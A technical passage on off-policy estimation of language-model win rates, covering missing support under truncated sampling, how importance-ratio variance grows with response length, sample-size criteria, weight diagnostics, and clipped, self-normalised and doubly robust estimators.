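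Wang and colleagues also tested whether likelihood ratios alone could correct for truncated sampling. Truncation made the 2-billion-parameter model's word choices drift towards more or less variety, depending on how the training run treated overlong responses. Weighting tokens by exact ratios left 98% of this drift. Weights cannot recover tokens that the sampler never drew. Rescaling the newer policy's probabilities over the kept tokens reduced the drift to about 4% of its original size.

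Mask replay changes the policy under evaluation. Let S be the set of tokens that the reference sampler kept at a given step. Replay divides the target policy's probability for each token in S by its total probability for S, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The ratio is then finite and the identity holds, but for the win rate of this modified policy. Suppose a newer model would continue "Donald" with "Trump" half the time and with "Duck" or "Glover" otherwise. Because GPT-2 large's mask excludes "Duck" and "Glover", the newer model always writes "Trump" under replay.

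In training this may do little harm, because the two policies are usually a few updates apart and keep nearly the same tokens. But a win-rate comparison may involve two quite different models. The modified policy then uses one model's probabilities but excludes the tokens that truncation removes from the other, and no developer plans to release such a policy. Turning truncation off avoids this problem, but only for comparisons not yet collected.

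Old datasets rarely include masks, so we would have to recompute them from the reference model and its decoding settings. Wang and colleagues found that about 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set because of small numerical differences between the sampling and training software. At that rate, if such tokens occur independently, about 11% of 200-token responses contain at least one and would appear to have zero probability under the policy that generated them. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding the sampled token to the set.

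### Bounds on the win rate without support

Suppose we leave the target policy alone and reweight anyway. Let δ be the probability, averaged over prompts, that π writes a response with no support. The change of measure now runs only over responses that π_ref can write, so each term of the identity loses the rest:

E[ w(Y⁽¹⁾) Z ] = W(π) − E[ Σ π(y|x) G(x, y) ], summing over responses y with no support

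As before, G(x, y) is the probability that y beats a random reference response. Because G lies between 0 and 1, the missing part of the win rate is between 0, if the unsupported responses always lose, and δ, if they always win. The estimate converges to a value m that is below the true win rate by this missing part.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) gives the corresponding result for data with one action and one reward per record. The bias there equals the expected reward on unsupported actions. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) adds that unsupported actions can differ between contexts. For a language model, δ could be close to zero on most prompts but large on some, such as requests for code.

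The average weight over all stored responses, winners and losers, reveals δ in principle. With full support it converges to 1. Without it, the sum again leaves out the unsupported responses, and the average converges to 1 − δ. This gives bounds that need no assumption about how raters would judge the missing responses:

m ≤ W(π) ≤ m + δ

If the reference policy in the last section's three-response example uses top-k with k = 2, it drops C and gives A and B probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The target policy still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and its win rate against this reference policy is 0.64. The ratios are 0.32 for A and 0.8 for B, and the average weight is 0.5. The estimate converges to 0.26, so the target policy appears to lose most comparisons when it actually wins most of them. The bounds of 0.26 and 0.76 contain the true win rate but don't show which policy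 is better. Mask replay would change the target policy into one that writes A 40% of the time and B 60%, with a win rate of 0.52.

If δ is at least one half, the bounds can never show whether the win rate is above or below one half. Since m cannot exceed 1 − δ, the lower bound is at most one half. The upper bound is at least δ, and therefore at least one half. When 1% of the target policy's probability at each token lies outside the kept set, δ passes one half at about 70 tokens.

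*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) extends the idea to responses that have some support, but very little. The analyst picks a largest acceptable weight R, removes the contribution of any response with a larger weight, and treats the removed probability as missing. The resulting confidence interval accounts for sampling error and the missing probability, and remains valid when support is limited. In the geometric example with b = 0.2, setting R just above 3,000 removes responses longer than 20 tokens. These have 1.2% of the target's probability, so the bounds are only 0.012 apart, even though the original ratio has an infinite second moment.

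### Why the data may not reveal the gap

If the target policy can produce responses that the reference policy cannot, computing the weights still raises no error. The reference policy generated every stored response, so each has a positive probability under that policy and a finite weight. The only sign of the missing support is an average weight below 1, and ordinary sampling error can mask that shortfall or produce one when no support is missing.

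With 1,000 comparisons there are 2,000 responses. In the geometric example with b = 0.3, where the second moment is 9, the average weight has a standard error of about 0.06, so we could not distinguish δ = 0.05 from full support. With b = 0.2 support is also complete, but responses longer than 11 tokens hold 8.6% of the target's probability, and the reference policy generates only one such response in 2,048. The dataset has a 38% chance of containing none. The average weight will then be around 0.91, and we might wrongly conclude that about 9% of the target policy's responses lack support.

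Using the wrong reference probabilities can remove the symptom. A truncated sampler draws each kept token with its original probability divided by the total probability of the kept tokens. But vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns probabilities from before truncation by default, as Wang and colleagues note. If we use these as the reference probabilities when evaluating the untruncated policy in the three-response example, every ratio is 1, so the average weight is 1 and the estimate is one half. The true win rate against the truncated version is 0.55, because the untruncated policy sometimes writes C.

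It is safer to estimate δ by generating responses from the target policy, scoring each under the reference policy's actual decoding rules, and finding the fraction with probability zero. This needs no raters or large weights, and with 1,000 independent prompts and one response to each, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. If the fraction is small but not negligible, raters can compare just the zero-probability responses with stored reference responses to the same prompts. The number of comparisons the target policy wins, divided by the total number of responses generated, estimates the part of the win rate that reweighting leaves out.

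## How large ratios inflate the variance

With full support, the reweighted estimate equals the win rate on average over repeated datasets, but a developer has only one dataset. The likely error of a single dataset's estimate depends on the estimate's variance. With n independent comparisons, this variance is that of an estimate from a single comparison, divided by n.

### The variance of one comparison

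The one-sided form is w(Y⁽¹⁾)Z. Its variance is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Because Z is either 0 or 1, the square is just w²Z, and averaging over the label and the opposing response replaces Z with G(x, y), the probability that y beats a random reference response:

one-sided variance = E_ref[ w²G ] − W²

Here E_ref averages over prompts and reference responses, and W is the win rate. The two-sided form is half the winner's ratio. Since y wins a comparison with probability 2π_ref(y|x)G(x, y), the mean square is ¼ × 2E_ref[w²G], and so

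two-sided variance = ½ E_ref[ w²G ] − W²

In the three-response example, the squared ratios of A, B and C are 0.16, 1 and 6.25, and E_ref[w²G] is 0.033 + 0.153 + 0.888 = 1.073. Response C accounts for 83% of this total, although the reference policy writes it only a fifth of the time. The win rate is 0.59, so the one-sided variance is 0.725 and the two-sided variance is 0.189. A fresh label, which is 1 with probability 0.59, has variance 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242. For a standard error of 0.01 we would need about 7,300 comparisons with the one-sided form, 2,400 fresh labels, or 1,900 comparisons with the two-sided form.

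The two-sided form does so well because its two terms can't both be nonzero. When one is above its mean, the other is zero, so their errors partly cancel. This makes the two-sided variance W²/2 less than half the one-sided variance. The cancellation matters less as the ratios grow. Once the one-sided variance is in the hundreds, W² is negligible, and using each comparison twice only about halves the variance.

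### Why old labels can beat new ones

It is surprising that a second-hand label can be worth more than a new one. To see why, we can rewrite the two-sided estimate from one comparison, with w₁ and w₂ for the two ratios:

(w₁ + w₂)/4 + (Z − ½)(w₁ − w₂)/2

The label is multiplied by the difference between the ratios. If the two policies are nearly the same, both ratios are close to 1, so the difference is close to zero and the rater's choice has almost no effect on the estimate. If the policies are identical, the variance is exactly zero, whereas a fresh label would have a variance of 0.25 because a win and a loss are equally likely.

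Reweighting has lower variance than collecting fresh labels when E_ref[w²G] is less than 2W, which means that the average ratio among the target policy's own winning responses is below 2. In the example it is 1.82. The average cannot exceed 2 if no individual ratio does, as is the case for a Best-of-2 policy. Reweighting old comparisons therefore never has higher variance than fresh labels for evaluating such a policy, regardless of response length or rater preferences.

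### The chi-square divergence

The variance formulas contain G, which we don't know in advance. Since G is at most 1, E_ref[w²G] is at most the second moment of the ratio, and this depends only on the two policies:

E_ref[w²] = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref), where χ² = E_ref[ (w − 1)² ]

The identity follows from expanding the square and using the fact that w has mean 1. The *chi-square divergence* χ² is another measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the policies agree. Because it squares the ratios, it is sensitive to responses that the target policy produces much more often than the reference policy does. In the example, the second moment is 1.63 and χ² is 0.63.

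If raters are indifferent, so that G is always one half, the two-sided variance is exactly χ²/4, compared with 1/4 for a fresh label. Each reweighted comparison then reduces the variance of the estimate as much as 1/χ² fresh labels would, so it is better than a fresh label when χ² is below 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the chi-square divergence appears in both sufficient and necessary conditions on the sample size for estimating averages of bounded functions, which include win-or-lose labels. A sample much larger than the second moment is enough.

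When the opponent generated none of the data, we must reweight both responses, which multiplies together the second moments of their importance ratios for each prompt. If the opponent is as far from the reference policy as the target is, the effect is like doubling the length of the responses.

### Growth with length

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its per-token ratios. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) use the fact that this product is a *martingale*, meaning that, given the tokens so far, the expected final ratio equals the current ratio. Extra tokens therefore leave the mean at 1 but never lower the second moment, and they can raise it.

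Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the formula for the case where the token ratios are independent of each other. If χ²ₜ is the average chi-square divergence between the two policies' distributions for token t, then

E_ref[w²] = (1 + χ²₁) × (1 + χ²₂) × … × (1 + χ²_T)

Suppose the reference policy chooses between two continuations at each token, each with probability 0.5. If the target policy picks one of them with probability 0.55, the importance ratio has a second moment of 1.01 per token, which compounds to about 145 over 500 tokens. If the probability is 0.6118, the second moment is 1.05 per token and about 4 × 10¹⁰ over 500 tokens. If raters are equally likely to prefer either response, a standard error of 0.01 would take about 360,000 comparisons in the first case and 10¹⁴ in the second, compared with 2,500 fresh labels.

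*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same growth in reinforcement learning, where trainers reweight responses from an older version of the model. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) adds that for long records of agents at work, the ratios can span several orders of magnitude, so a few responses dominate the average.

Real token ratios are dependent, which can make the second moment much larger or smaller than it would be if they were independent. If the target policy opens with "Sure" 60% of the time instead of 50% and otherwise continues exactly as the reference policy would, the second moment is 1.04 at any length. Under a best-of-N policy, a whole response's ratio is at most N, so the second moment is also at most N at any length.

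Averaging the per-token second moment across prompts can also lead to an underestimate of the variance. Suppose the policies agree completely on half the prompts and have a second moment of 1.02 per token on the other half. The average is again 1.01 per token, but the second moment over 500 tokens is about 10,000, compared with 145 if every prompt had a per-token second moment of 1.01. Almost all of the 10,000 comes from the prompts where the policies disagree.

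Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially under conditions they describe as mild, including that the process keeps returning to similar states. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because its state is the whole text so far, which never recurs. A simpler argument, which doesn't assume independence, shows that if the chi-square divergence for the next token is at least c after every possible beginning, the second moment of the ratio is at least (1 + c)^T for a response of T tokens. The variance therefore grows exponentially with length if the policies keep disagreeing throughout the response, but it need not if they differ in only a few places.

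In some problems we can shorten the product. To correct the training signal for token t, Zhang and colleagues multiply the ratios only through token t, and they prove that this product has lower variance than the full ratio. This doesn't help with win rates, because the rater judges the finished response and the probability of a win may depend on every token in it.

### How many comparisons are enough

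The variance may overstate the number of comparisons needed. A dataset that includes an enormous ratio gives a very inaccurate estimate. Because the variance squares errors, a few such datasets can make the variance large even when almost all others give good estimates.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, ask instead how large a sample makes the estimate close to the truth with high probability. Their answer is roughly e^L, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target policy from the reference policy:

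L = E_π[ log w ]

More precisely, applied to win rates, their theorem says that with n = e^(L+t) comparisons the average absolute error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √P( log w > L + t/2 )

where the probability is over responses from the target policy. In the other direction, with only e^(L−t) comparisons the average weight will probably fall well short of 1, provided that log w is rarely much below L. The average weight is the sum of the estimated win rate and the estimated loss rate, so at least one of the two must then be too low as well.

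The result is informative only if log w stays close to its mean under the target policy. If log w typically differs from its mean by s, the required sample size is between e^(L−s) and e^(L+s), up to constants. With independent tokens, L grows in proportion to length and s grows with its square root, so for long responses the exponent is fairly well determined relative to its size, but the sample size is still uncertain by a factor of about e^s in either direction. In the two-continuation example with a probability of 0.6118 and 500 tokens, L is 12.6 and s is about 5, so the required sample is 300,000 comparisons, multiplied or divided by about 140.

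| Tokens | Second moment, probability 0.55 | e^L, probability 0.55 | Second moment, probability 0.6118 | e^L, probability 0.6118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 17,000 | 155 |
| 500 | 145 | 12 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 150 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10¹⁰ |

The KL figure, e^L, is never larger than the second moment, because e^L is the geometric mean of w under the target policy and the second moment is the arithmetic mean. When log w is roughly normal, e^L is about the square root of the second moment. This is far smaller, but it still grows exponentially with length.

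The figure e^L also can't be used directly as the number of comparisons to collect. Bringing the first term of the error bound down to 0.05 requires t = 12, or about 160,000 times e^L comparisons. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best possible bounds, so the true requirement may be far lower. Their theorem locates, on a logarithmic scale, the sample size at which the estimate starts to become informative.

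Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate threshold with an exact one. They consider a sequence of increasingly hard problems, such as ever longer responses, in which the sample size also grows. Applied to win rates, their theorem implies that the ratio of the one-sided estimate to the true value converges to 1 if and only if w/(nW) tends to zero in probability for a winning response from the target policy. In other words, the weight of a typical winning response from the target must be negligible compared with the number of comparisons. The KL rule is only approximate because it uses the mean of log w, which a few extreme responses can pull away from the typical value. Beh and colleagues also show that the estimate converges whenever log n is much larger than the relevant KL divergence, even if log w isn't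 concentrated.

The KL and chi-square criteria concern different measures of error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that when the second moment is infinite, the mean squared error can be infinite too, while the average absolute error is moderate once the sample is large enough by the KL criterion. That may be enough for a developer who wants a rough idea of the win rate, but one who wants to report a standard error needs the variance, and therefore the chi-square criterion.

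### Policies trained with a KL penalty

For one important class of target policies we can write the ratio down. Developers often train a model to maximise its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, as Xu and colleagues describe. For a given prompt, define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )  and  π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

(This Z(x) is a normalising constant, not a label.) Substituting π* into the training objective turns it into

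β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. Its likelihood ratio is

w(x, y) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

If the rewards for each prompt lie within an interval of width R, then Z(x) is at least exp(r_min/β), so the ratio w is at most e^(R/β), whatever the length of the response. The second moment of w has a smaller bound, cosh²(R/2β). For R = 2 and β = 1, the ratio is at most 7.4 and the second moment at most 2.4, which is manageable. With β = 0.1, the bounds rise to about 5 × 10⁸ and 10⁸.

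Whether the bound is useful depends on the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards have no natural limit. When the objective is total preference with penalty τ, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, the reward is replaced by G, which lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio is at most e^(1/τ), or about 22,000 for τ = 0.1.

Physicists call distributions of this form *Gibbs measures*, with the reward as negative energy and 1/β as the inverse temperature. Chatterjee and Diaconis work out their sample-size rule for this family. The fluctuation s is the standard deviation of the reward under the trained policy divided by β, so a small β increases both the required sample size and the uncertainty about it.

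This analysis describes the exact optimum, but a real training run ends at a different policy. A network that has learned to raise the reward may also have changed its wording in ways that don't affect the reward. R/β doesn't limit how much these changes add to the ratio, and they can accumulate token by token over a long response. The formula is a reasonable guide to how β affects the weights, but it isn't a substitute for computing them.

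### How a bad estimate can look stable

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the danger with two binomial distributions, which we can recast as language models. Each response has 100 tokens, and each token is either plain or enthusiastic. The reference policy chooses the enthusiastic token half the time, and the target policy chooses it 70% of the time. Raters have no preference between the two kinds of token, so the true win rate is 0.5.

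About 84% of the target policy's responses contain at least 66 enthusiastic tokens, compared with one in 1,100 of the reference policy's. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, there is a 41% chance that no winning response contains that many. When that happens, the estimated win rate averages about 0.08 and the standard error computed from the data is about 0.03, so a developer would be very confident that the target policy rarely wins.

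If such a response does appear and wins, it makes the estimate too high. A winning response with 70 enthusiastic tokens, a typical number for the target policy, has a ratio of about 3,700. It alone adds 1.9 to the estimate, pushing it above 1, the maximum possible win rate.

The ratios have a *heavy tail*, meaning that most are close to zero and their mean of 1 depends on rare, very large ones. The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem to make the estimate roughly normal. With a finite variance this holds for large enough n, but here n would have to be far larger than 1,000. Until then, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally much too high. A dataset without the large ratios gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is far too low.

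It is also unsafe to keep adding comparisons until the standard error is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, common to all pairs of distributions, by which the estimated variance will very probably have dropped below the tolerance. Some pairs need arbitrarily large samples for an accurate estimate, so this stopping rule must sometimes stop too early. Their bound on the common sample size is around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem alone doesn't establish a practical problem. The binomial example shows that the problem also occurs at ordinary sample sizes.

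### Effective sample size

The most common warning sign is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

ESS equals the number of observations when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, write the effective fraction, ESS/n, as 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With enough data, this fraction approaches 1/(1 + χ²), so it can be used to estimate the chi-square divergence, χ².

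In the enthusiastic example, the effective sample size (ESS) correctly warns of the problem. In the datasets that miss the important responses, it is typically around 7 out of 1,000, even though the standard error looks fine. A very low ESS is good evidence that the estimate is unreliable.

ESS can understate or overstate how much information the comparisons hold. It can be too low because it ignores the labels and the cancellation in the two-sided form. In the three-response example, the effective fraction is 61%, yet 1,000 comparisons are as informative as about 1,280 fresh labels. ESS is too high when the sample has missed the largest ratios. In the enthusiastic example, the second moment is about 2.8 million, so the long-run effective fraction is less than one in a million, not seven in a thousand.

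A high ESS doesn't show that the reference policy covers what the target policy writes. Landesberg and Narayan make this precise with a lower bound on the standard error. Take any set of responses that has probability α under the target policy and β under the reference policy (not the KL penalty this time), and let σ be the smallest standard deviation of the outcome within the set. Then

standard error ≥ σα / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

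where χ² compares the two policies within the set. The reason is that the ratio must average α/β over the set, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average. For the responses with at least 66 enthusiastic tokens, α is 0.84, β is 0.0009 and σ is 0.5, so with 1,000 comparisons the one-sided form has a standard error of at least 0.44. Adjusting the weights to make them more equal raises ESS, but it can't add responses that the reference policy didn't write.

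### Tail diagnostics

Another approach is to look at the distribution of the largest ratios. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the top of the sample. With S ratios, they use the largest 3√S or the top fifth, whichever is fewer. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, describes how heavy the tail is. A distribution with positive shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k, so the variance is infinite when k is above 0.5, and the mean is also infinite when k is above 1.

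Vehtari and colleagues recommend trusting their smoothed estimate only if k̂ is below 0.7, or below 1 − 1/log₁₀ S for samples under about 2,000. Their rule of thumb for the minimum sample is 10^(1/(1−k)), which gives 100 draws at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, and ten billion at 0.9. At 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, instead of four times as many. These figures assume the largest weights are smoothed, and raw weights need more draws. According to R Documentation's *pareto-k-diagnostic*, the effective sample size is overestimated when k̂ is over the threshold, so the two diagnostics are best read together.

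Every capped language model has bounded ratios, but k̂ can still be useful because a sample of realistic size may come nowhere near the bound. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a distribution chosen to keep the ratios bounded, and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had non-negligible weights. At 1,024, the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any observed ratio, and k̂ correctly indicated that the estimate was behaving as if the variance were infinite.

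Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a simpler statistic, the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, averaged over repeated samples. They suggest treating the sample as large enough when this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. They also give an example where this test fails, and k̂ and ESS fail on it too.

In a language-model version of this, the target policy gives a fixed refusal half the time and otherwise answers exactly as the reference policy does. The reference policy gives that refusal once in a million responses, so a dataset of 1,000 comparisons will almost certainly not contain it. Every stored response then has a ratio of one half. Because these weights are all equal, ESS is at its maximum and there is no tail to fit. The estimated win rate is 0.25 whatever the labels are, with a standard error of zero, but the true win rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75,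 depending on how often raters prefer the refusal.

Vehtari and colleagues say they have never seen such a case in their simulations and applications, except in very small samples. It may be more common with language models, since training a model to give a stock answer is ordinary practice. The average weight reveals this case, because it is 0.5 when it should be 1. This check is possible only because language models supply complete probabilities, and it does not work if the analyst first rescales the weights to average 1.

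Diagnostics computed from the stored responses can't measure the ratios of responses that weren't stored. As with missing support, it is safer to score new responses from the target policy, this time comparing their ratios with n, as the condition of Beh and colleagues suggests. In the refusal example, half of the generated responses would have a ratio of 500,000, compared with 1,000 comparisons. In the enthusiastic example, the median ratio would be about 3,700.

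## Estimators that reduce the variance

Diagnostics can show that a few large ratios dominate an estimate, but they don't make it more accurate. To improve the estimate, we can shrink the large ratios, which usually adds bias, or subtract the predictable part of each label, so that the ratios multiply smaller numbers.

### Clipping

*Clipping* replaces every ratio above a chosen limit M with M. The estimate is then the average of ½ min(w(winner), M). Since this never raises a weight, the clipped estimate is too low on average. Repeating the change of measure with the clipped weight gives

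bias = −Σ_y max( 0, π(y|x) − M π_ref(y|x) ) G(x, y), averaged over prompts

In the three-response example with M = 2, only C's weight exceeds the limit. The target policy writes C with probability 0.5, but after clipping, C counts as if that probability were 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. C wins 71% of its comparisons, so the estimate converges to 0.59 − 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.519 instead of 0.59.

In return, clipping bounds the variance regardless of response length. The square of the clipped weight is at most M × w, and w averages 1, so the second moment of the clipped weight is at most M. By the same argument, the variance of the two-sided estimator is at most MW/2, so its standard error can't exceed 0.1 with M = 100 and 5,000 comparisons.

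In the example, clipping lowers the variance per comparison from 0.189 to 0.108. The squared bias is 0.005 however much data we have, so clipping gives a lower mean squared error only up to about 16 comparisons. A fixed limit M therefore makes sense for small datasets or extreme ratios. If M grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, the estimate's bias and variance both go to zero.

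The bounds for missing support also apply to clipping. If κ is the share of the target policy's probability that clipping removes, and the clipped estimate converges to m, then W lies between m and m + κ. To estimate κ, we generate responses from the target policy and average 1 − M/w over them, counting zero where w is below M. In the example of the enthusiastic policy, with M = 100, m is 0.13 and κ is 0.75. The bounds are 0.13 and 0.87, so we learn little about W from the data.

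A single clipping limit M also affects long responses more than short ones, because their ratios are more extreme. If raters like long answers, clipping removes weight mostly from winners. Zhang and colleagues face the same problem when they clip the running product of token ratios in training. Their limits on the logarithm of the product widen with the square root of the token's position, because the logarithm's standard deviation grows at that rate when token ratios are independent. Using such limits to estimate win rates would spread the clipping more evenly across short and long responses, but the variance would again grow with length.

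Xu and colleagues clip ratios to between 0.04 and 2.5 when training a policy, but allow them to reach 100 when testing the accuracy of their win-rate estimates with known reference probabilities.

### Self-normalisation

Plain reweighting divides by the number of comparisons. *Self-normalisation* divides by the total weight instead:

Ŵ_SN = Σ w(winner) / Σ [ w(winner) + w(loser) ]

The winners' weights average 2W and the sum of the two weights averages 2, so the ratio converges to W, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose C wins all ten comparisons, five against A, three against B and two against another C. Plain reweighting gives 1.25, while self-normalisation gives 25/35, or 0.71.

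The estimate is biased because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) proves that this bias vanishes as the sample grows, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) shows that it shrinks like 1/n for bounded outcomes such as labels. The standard error shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison. In the three-response example, the bias is about −0.01/n, while the variance per comparison falls from 0.189 to 0.066.

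This large gain comes from errors that the numerator and denominator share. When a sample contains too many C responses, both sums rise and the excess partly cancels. The gain isn't guaranteed. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports synthetic tests in which self-normalisation reduced the error in some settings with very high ratios, but elsewhere changed it little or made it slightly worse. Self-normalisation also doesn't remove the growth with length, since the error bounds in *Importance Sampling* (2015) are still proportional to the square root of the ratio's second moment divided by the sample size.

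Self-normalisation relies on the weights averaging 1, which they don't when support is missing. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the bias then no longer disappears with more data. In the top-k example, where the reference policy never writes C, the estimate converges to 0.26/0.5 = 0.52, although the true win rate is 0.64. The same paper warns against choosing policies by this estimate, because moving probability away from the observed data can shrink the denominator and so raise a policy's score.

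Self-normalisation also hides the problem. In the refusal example, the self-normalised estimate is exactly 0.5 whatever the labels are, so the average weight is worth checking before dividing by it.

### Ratios borrowed from training

Reinforcement learning for language models uses several other modified ratios. They estimate something other than the win rate, though they would be convenient to reuse because the training code already computes them.

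Shen and colleagues give a general way to find what a reweighted estimate converges to. Replacing the true ratio w with another weight φ(w) amounts to averaging over a different distribution Q, which is proportional to π_ref × φ(w). If we clip at 2 in the three-response example and then self-normalise, Q gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44, and the estimate converges to Q's win rate, 0.577. With many prompts, Q also gives less weight to the prompts where clipping removes the most weight.

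**Length-normalised ratios** take the T-th root of the ratio for a response of T tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that because the reward is for a whole response, the weight should be too. They then take the root to reduce the variance and to keep responses of different lengths in one numerical range. For responses of a fixed length T, this implies

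Q(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−1/T) × π(y|x)^(1/T)

*ReSPO* (2026) notes that Q moves towards the sampling policy as T grows. The enthusiastic policy uses the enthusiastic token 70% of the time over 100 tokens, but Q uses it only 50.2% of the time, close to the reference policy's 50%. If raters always prefer the more enthusiastic response, the enthusiastic policy's true win rate is 99.8%, but the two-sided formula with length-normalised ratios gives 47%. If raters always prefer the less enthusiastic response, the true win rate is 0.2% and the estimate is 45%.

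Normalisation also gives equal weights to responses with the same average log-ratio per token. At an average of 0.05, responses of 10 and 100 tokens both get a weight of 1.05, while their true ratios are 1.6 and 148.

PPO and GRPO, two standard training algorithms, use **per-token ratios**, weighting each token by its own ratio. Zhang and colleagues explain that this ignores how likely each policy was to reach that point in the text. For responses of a fixed length, weighting by the ratio for token t alone gives the win rate of a policy that takes token t from π and every other token from π_ref. Averaging over positions gives the win rate of a policy that takes one token per response from π, at a random position, and the rest from π_ref. For the enthusiastic policy with raters who always prefer enthusiasm, this win rate is about 0.51.

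Shen and colleagues propose a smooth alternative that applies to the whole response and pushes its weight towards zero as the ratio grows large. One of their settings uses φ(w) = w² exp(3(1 − w)). Under this setting, C has a true ratio of 2.5 but gets a weight of only 0.07. Even after self-normalisation, the three-response estimate is 0.45, so the better policy appears to lose.

These methods may still be good for training, which needs a direction that improves the policy. A biased but stable direction can work well, and Zheng and colleagues report that their method trains more stably than GRPO. But their clipping range runs from 0.9997 to 1.0004, and weights within that range would put every estimated win rate within 0.0002 of one half.

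### Subtracting a baseline

The remaining estimators keep the true ratios and change what they multiply. As before, the two-sided estimate from one comparison is

(w₁ + w₂)/4 + (Z − ½)(w₁ − w₂)/2

With full support, the first term has a mean of exactly ½. Its random variation contains no information about the win rate, so we can replace the term with ½, a technique called a *control variate*. The estimator remains unbiased, and in the three-response example its variance falls from 0.189 to 0.071. If raters are indifferent, the variance halves, from χ²/4 to χ²/8.

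When the ratios are large, this centred version has lower variance than plain reweighting if the high-ratio responses win more than about a quarter of their comparisons. If they nearly always lose, plain reweighting does better because it multiplies most of the large ratios by zero.

The ½ subtracted from the label is in effect a prediction that raters are indifferent. A fitted preference model can make a better prediction.

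### The doubly robust estimator

Let ĝ be the fitted preference model and ŵ the ratio computed with the available reference probabilities, which may be wrong. Xu and colleagues' estimator averages the following quantity over the stored comparisons:

ψ = ½ E_{y∼π}[ ĝ(X, y, Y⁽¹⁾) + ĝ(X, y, Y⁽²⁾) ] + ½ [ ŵ(Y⁽¹⁾) − ŵ(Y⁽²⁾) ] × [ Z − ĝ(X, Y⁽¹⁾, Y⁽²⁾) ]

The first part is the direct method's estimate. The second part is the preference model's error on the comparison that a rater judged, reweighted towards the target policy.

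When Y⁽¹⁾ is C and Y⁽²⁾ is A, a perfect preference model predicts that C wins with probability 0.8. The target policy's responses beat C with probability 0.38 and A with probability 0.68, so the direct part is the average of these, 0.53. If C wins, the correction is ½ × 2.1 × 0.2 = 0.21 and ψ is 0.74. If A wins, the correction is −0.84 and ψ is −0.31. Since C wins with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2, the corrections average to zero.

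We approximate the expectation over y by sampling K responses from π per prompt. This adds at most 0.25/K to the variance per comparison and involves no large importance ratios. Xu and colleagues used K = 8.

Earlier versions of the estimator use one response and one outcome per record. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies it to texts with numerical ratings and shows that it has lower variance than plain weighting if the outcome model predicts better than a constant and there are many more generated texts than rated ones. Using each comparison in both orders reduces the variance further. If we weighted only Y⁽¹⁾, the variance of the correction in the three-response example would be 0.331 instead of 0.056.

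### Why one correct model is enough

*Double robustness* means that the estimator converges to W if either the preference model or the reference probabilities are right.

Suppose first that the preference model is right, so ĝ = g. Given the prompt and both responses, the label has mean g, so the error Z − g has mean zero. The ratios depend only on the prompt and the responses, so multiplying the error by them keeps its mean at zero, even if the ratios are wrong. The direct part averages the true g over responses from π and opponents generated by π_ref, so its mean is W.

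Now suppose that the reference probabilities are right, so ŵ = w, and the preference model is wrong. Let D be the mean of the direct part. The reweighting identity gives

E[ ½ (w₁ − w₂) Z ] = W − ½

The same steps work with ĝ in place of the label, provided that its predictions for the two orders of a pair add up to one:

E[ ½ (w₁ − w₂) ĝ ] = D − ½

The mean of ψ is therefore D + (W − ½) − (D − ½) = W. The preference model's error cancels because it enters twice with opposite signs. In both cases, the average converges to its mean by the law of large numbers.

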